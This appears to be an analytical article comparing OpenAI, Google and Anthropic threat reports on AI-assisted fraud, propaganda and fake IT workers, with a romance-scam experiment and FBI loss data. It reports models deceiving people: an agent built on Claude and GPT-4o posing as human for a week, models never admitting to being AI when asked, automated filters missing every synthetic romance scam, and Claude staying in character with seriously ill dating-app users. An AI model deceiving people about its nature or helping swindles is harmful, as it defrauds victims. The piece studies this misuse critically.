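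In "Fish Food", the campaign around the Russian media network Rybar, one user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but the obvious explanation is the audience each account already had. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients and edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign of the work on the ground.

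Marketing firms and state propagandists can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that looked like the work of a marketing company. OpenAI had exposed the campaign a year earlier, and the operators had since also used other companies' tools to make YouTube videos.

The state-linked propagandists in Google's January 2025 report used Gemini for research, drafting messages and personas, translation, and advice on reaching more people. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of this use. In these tasks Gemini assisted a person, which required much less of the model than running a hundred accounts for paying clients.

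An influence campaign can reach many people even when the model plays a small role. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one built on fake journalists. The Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In their internal reports, operatives of both campaigns boasted of news coverage and of a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI looked into the campaigns they mentioned and found that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did.

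The Russian operators also ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that much of what it published was their own original research. The public material that the operators produced with ChatGPT included fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven invented names, but the social media comments they generated with ChatGPT attracted little attention.

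## How much the models helped

Uplift can mean that a model let scammers do something they couldn't do before, or that it let them do more of the same with fewer people or less skill. A scam centre that replaces its interpreters with ChatGPT has gained in the second way. If it could never have found a Kinyarwanda interpreter, it has arguably gained in the first way too, although task scams are not new.

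The companies disagree partly because they use different tests for how much a model helped. Google mostly asks whether attackers have a capability that no one had before. Anthropic tends to ask what a particular group could have done without the model, which is a much easier test to pass.

| Date | Company | Verdict | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Google | Productivity gains, no novel capabilities | State hackers, propaganda |
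| August 2025 | Anthropic | AI at all stages of fraud, less skill needed | Fraud, hacking |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | AI fitted "into existing scam playbooks" | Scams |
| November 2025 | Google | A shift to novel AI-enabled malware | Malware |
| February 2026 | Google | No breakthrough capabilities | State hackers, propaganda |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | AI text alone not decisive, distribution important | Scams, propaganda |
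| May 2026 | Google | "Industrial-scale" use of AI | Software exploits, malware |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | No novel technique, much larger scale | Fake dating apps |
| November 2026 | Google | A move to autonomous multi-agent frameworks | Hacking |

### Google's shift was about malware

Google's assessment seems to change the most, but very little of the change concerns fraud. In November 2025 Google listed five malicious programs with novel AI features, none of which persuades anyone to send money. It had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. Russian state hackers used one of the three against Ukraine. While running, it got Windows commands from a language model and used them to collect documents.

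The size of the shift was unclear even for malware. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google, wrote that attackers were "experimenting" with such programs, but in the next sentence described a shift from experimentation to wider use.

The part of the November update closest to fraud was a survey of adverts for AI tools on criminal forums. Almost every notable tool supported phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware. Some sellers also offered fake images for passing banks' identity checks on new customers.

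Three months later Google wrote that it had seen no breakthrough by state hackers or propagandists. But it described "rapport-building phishing", in which a model helps an attacker keep up a believable conversation before sending a malicious file. An Iranian group, for example, gave Gemini a target's biography to help craft a persona that the target might respond to. The technique is similar to a romance scam, with the file in place of the fake investment. Google attributed it to government-backed hackers and didn't assess whether scammers had gained from it.

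The "industrial-scale" use of May 2026 again mostly involved software. Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws. In the same update, Google wrote that attackers most commonly use models as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting. In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) summarised the September update as a warning that criminals and states were using AI to automate and scale their attacks.

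Google covers consumer scams in a series separate from its threat reports. *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes how Google uses AI to detect and prevent these scams. The threat reports are therefore a poor guide to whether Google thinks scammers have gained more from AI since January 2025.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic concluded about fraud

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily for scaling and efficiency. By this account, the models helped scammers do more of what they already did but gave them little that was new.

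In February 2026 OpenAI said that the way scammers distribute a scam, such as through the targeted adverts in "Date Bait", plays a significant role in its success, however much AI they use. It noted that swindlers reached victims by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century.

An advert can bring a man to a chatbot, but it can't keep him paying for "missions" over the following days. In OpenAI's cases, scammers used the models mostly after the first contact, so the models could still be important even if good adverts mattered a great deal.

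"Date Bait" also shows a model helping scammers in a way that victims never see. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between supervisors who spoke Chinese and workers who spoke Indonesian. The workers could presumably have written to Indonesian men without a model, but the translation let supervisors manage staff with whom they shared no language.

In August 2025, Anthropic made the broader claim that fraudsters had built AI into all stages of their work, from profiling victims to creating false identities, and that AI had lowered the skill needed for serious crime. But each of its fraud cases covered a different part of that work, so the cases are better evidence that fraudsters collectively use AI at every stage than that any single group does.

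The three tests of speed, scale and depth come from the hacking part of the September 2026 report, and they are easier to apply to hacking than to fraud. In one hacking case, Anthropic reported that intruders took login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and that AI agents did nearly all the work. For the fake dating apps, it said only that the studio used no novel technique and worked at a much larger scale than the Telegram bot of 2025.

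Even that comparison is weak, because the two figures count different groups. The bot's more than 10,000 monthly users were its customers, while the apps' figure of at least 25,000 counts the people they targeted. If a tenth of the bot's users each wrote to 25 people, they would have reached as many. One studio ran thousands of personas at once, which is stronger evidence of scale. But Anthropic didn't report how much money the apps took, so the added harm is unknown.

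### The fake IT workers

All three companies report a fraud in which people working for North Korea apply for remote technology jobs at Western firms under false or borrowed identities. Their wages help fund the regime. The scheme is older than ChatGPT. Google saw only its early steps, the job research and cover letters.

In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts that produced résumés, cover letters and online profiles for invented job applicants, as well as personas to act as their references. Once the applicants appeared to have been hired, the operators used ChatGPT for coding tasks, messages to colleagues and excuses for avoiding video calls. By June 2025, the operators were trying to automate writing résumés to match each job description, and were also generating answers to interview questions. OpenAI said it couldn't assess how well any of this worked.

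Anthropic made a much stronger claim in August 2025, reporting that the workers did not appear able to write code, fix errors or even communicate professionally without Claude, yet were holding down jobs. North Korea had previously needed years to train such workers, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this bottleneck.

If that is right, it is the clearest uplift in any of the fraud cases, because the scheme is old but Claude lets people who can't program do a programmer's job. But Anthropic inferred what the workers couldn't do from what they asked Claude to do. Many competent programmers now have a model write most of their code, and their logs might look similar. Basic questions about the work or everyday English are better evidence of dependence than the amount of code. The logs also overrepresent people who rely heavily on Claude, because skilled workers who rarely ask for help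 would hardly appear in them.

The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI's evidence is strongest on applications, where automation lets the same people apply for more jobs, while Anthropic's is strongest on the work after hiring, where the model makes up for missing skill. Neither company could say how many more workers North Korea had placed because of the models.

### Three checks for every scam

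OpenAI estimates that there are up to three protective uses of ChatGPT for every use in a scam. This ratio doesn't measure the balance of good and harm, because uses differ enormously in their effects. A scammer can ask for one cold message and text it to thousands of phones, while someone who asks about a suspicious text might not have replied anyway. OpenAI's published example was of the latter kind, since one of its own investigators had pasted in the scam text.

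Three protective uses for every scam use would cancel out the harm only if each protective use prevented, on average, at least a third of the loss that the average scam use caused, but nobody knows either average.

The ratio is probably also too favourable to OpenAI, because it leaves out any scam use the company fails to recognise. People who want to check a message usually say so, which makes their requests easy to count, while scammers often make theirs look like ordinary translation. The figure is also qualified by "up to", so it gives only the top of a range.

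The models also help people recognize scams. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for people who asked about it.

### A chatbot against human "scammers"

A direct test of how much a model helps scammers would compare those who have one with similar scammers who don't. Gressel and colleagues came closest, in an experiment on the trust-building stage of a romance-baiting scam.

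The researchers recruited volunteers through a university and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was a software agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. The volunteers believed both were human. The agent waited before replying and made small typing errors to make its messages look more human. All the conversations were platonic.

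On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a real scam's fake trading app. The agent succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the humans with 18%. Volunteers also gave the agent higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007, meaning a gap at least this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference). They sent the agent between 70% and 80% of their messages.

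With 22 people in the final sample, those percentages mean that about ten volunteers obeyed the agent and four obeyed the human. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent, a simple paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If nobody obeyed both, the p-value is about 0.18, which most researchers would not count as a clear result. The finding on compliance is therefore less certain than the finding on trust.

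There are other reasons for caution:

- The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, with months of practice and threats hanging over them, would probably do better.
- The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, with different pretexts.
- The volunteers had agreed to keep talking. Real scammers lose many of their targets in the first few messages.
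- Installing a free app costs nothing. Ten people out of 22 would not necessarily have sent their savings to a stranger.

Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers were probably more digitally literate than typical victims, so the true risk may be greater. That is plausible, but people in a university study also have good reason to think they won't be seriously harmed.

After the volunteers learned that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this mostly to hindsight. Many may instead have noticed something odd earlier and not let it bother them, which would be at least as useful to a scammer as their noticing nothing.

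The trial mainly tested whether a model can replace a worker. It did not test how much ChatGPT helps a worker who uses it while chatting with targets, which is how most scam centres operate. The result is fairly strong evidence that a 2025 model could keep a stranger's trust for a week on its own, and current models are far more capable.

The researchers also tested whether safeguards would interfere. They gave three companies' models the agent's instructions and asked them, 100 times in total and in several wordings, whether they were AIs. None of the replies disclosed that they came from an AI. The researchers then ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations through three automated filters. None of the filters correctly identified any of the romance scams, although Meta's had caught 98% of fake tax scams. The early stages of a romance scam consist of friendly conversation, and the filters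 screened for threats, abuse or obvious crime.

### What former workers add

Gressel and colleagues' interviews with scam-centre insiders cover the arrangement that the trial left out, and they support OpenAI's description of AI as an efficiency tool. ChatGPT was in daily use, but fewer than 35% of the people asked about AI described attempts at automation, such as having a model vary the opening messages. An AI specialist at one syndicate said that language models saved time and made the scripts more convincing.

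Scam centres already had much of what a model supplies, including detailed scripts and managers who could train newcomers with no experience. Models probably helped most with languages. Insiders described targeting people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian at close to native level, which scripts alone would not have allowed.

These accounts describe how people worked, and few low-level workers would have known how much money the model brought in. For safety, the researchers did not record the conversations and relied on notes taken during and after each one.

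### What victims reported to the FBI

The newest official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public. Of about a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) had an "AI related" label. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the total.

| Type of fraud | All losses | AI-labelled losses | AI share of losses | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-labelled |
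|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | $14,700 | $18,200 |

In the top row, the average loss in AI-labelled complaints is about double the average for all complaints. Most of that gap arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19% of the AI-labelled complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud the gap shrinks to about a fifth, and in romance fraud the AI-labelled losses are smaller on average.

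The label depends on what victims notice and report. A victim can often spot a fake celebrity video, but can't tell that a scammer used ChatGPT to translate a message. The FBI says that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. The label may also cover some cases for the wrong reason, for example if a victim mentions a fake investment advertised as an AI trading system.

The undercount could be very large. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If those groups use ChatGPT as routinely as the interviews suggest, AI played some part in most of those losses. That would not mean AI caused them, and the same groups were stealing billions before they had chatbots.

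The employment figures have another gap. The FBI describes job applicants whose lips don't match their voices in online interviews, and says the goal generally seems to be access to company networks, with little direct financial loss. An employer who pays a salary to a fake IT worker and gets usable code in return may report no loss.

The FBI's tables for older victims show that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet. Total reported losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, and then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. The faster growth before ChatGPT is some evidence against the claim that chatbots set off an explosion in fraud. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, because many other things changed in those years, including the pandemic and the price of cryptocurrency.

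### Criticism of the reports

The sharpest public criticism so far concerned hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused those behind such claims of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had a stake in the debate, since Meta had released open models. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators defenders could use to check its account.

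Anthropic's September 2026 report partly meets the objection by including indicators for several cases, among them the dating apps. An outsider can use a web domain to confirm that an app existed, but not to check how many personas Claude played or how much the studio gained from it. To judge how much the models helped, readers still have to trust the company's reading of logs they can't see.

The companies have a clear commercial interest in these reports. On the day of its November 2026 threat update, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a security product built on Gemini. Anthropic used part of its September report to accuse seven Chinese labs, all competitors, of copying Claude's abilities.

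These interests push the verdicts in different directions. A company that sells protection or wants stricter rules has a reason to make the threat look large, while one with a popular chatbot has a reason to play down its product's role. OpenAI's modest verdict on scams is in its own interest. The most credible details are those that embarrass the company publishing them, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude stayed in character with dating-app users who had told it they were seriously ill.
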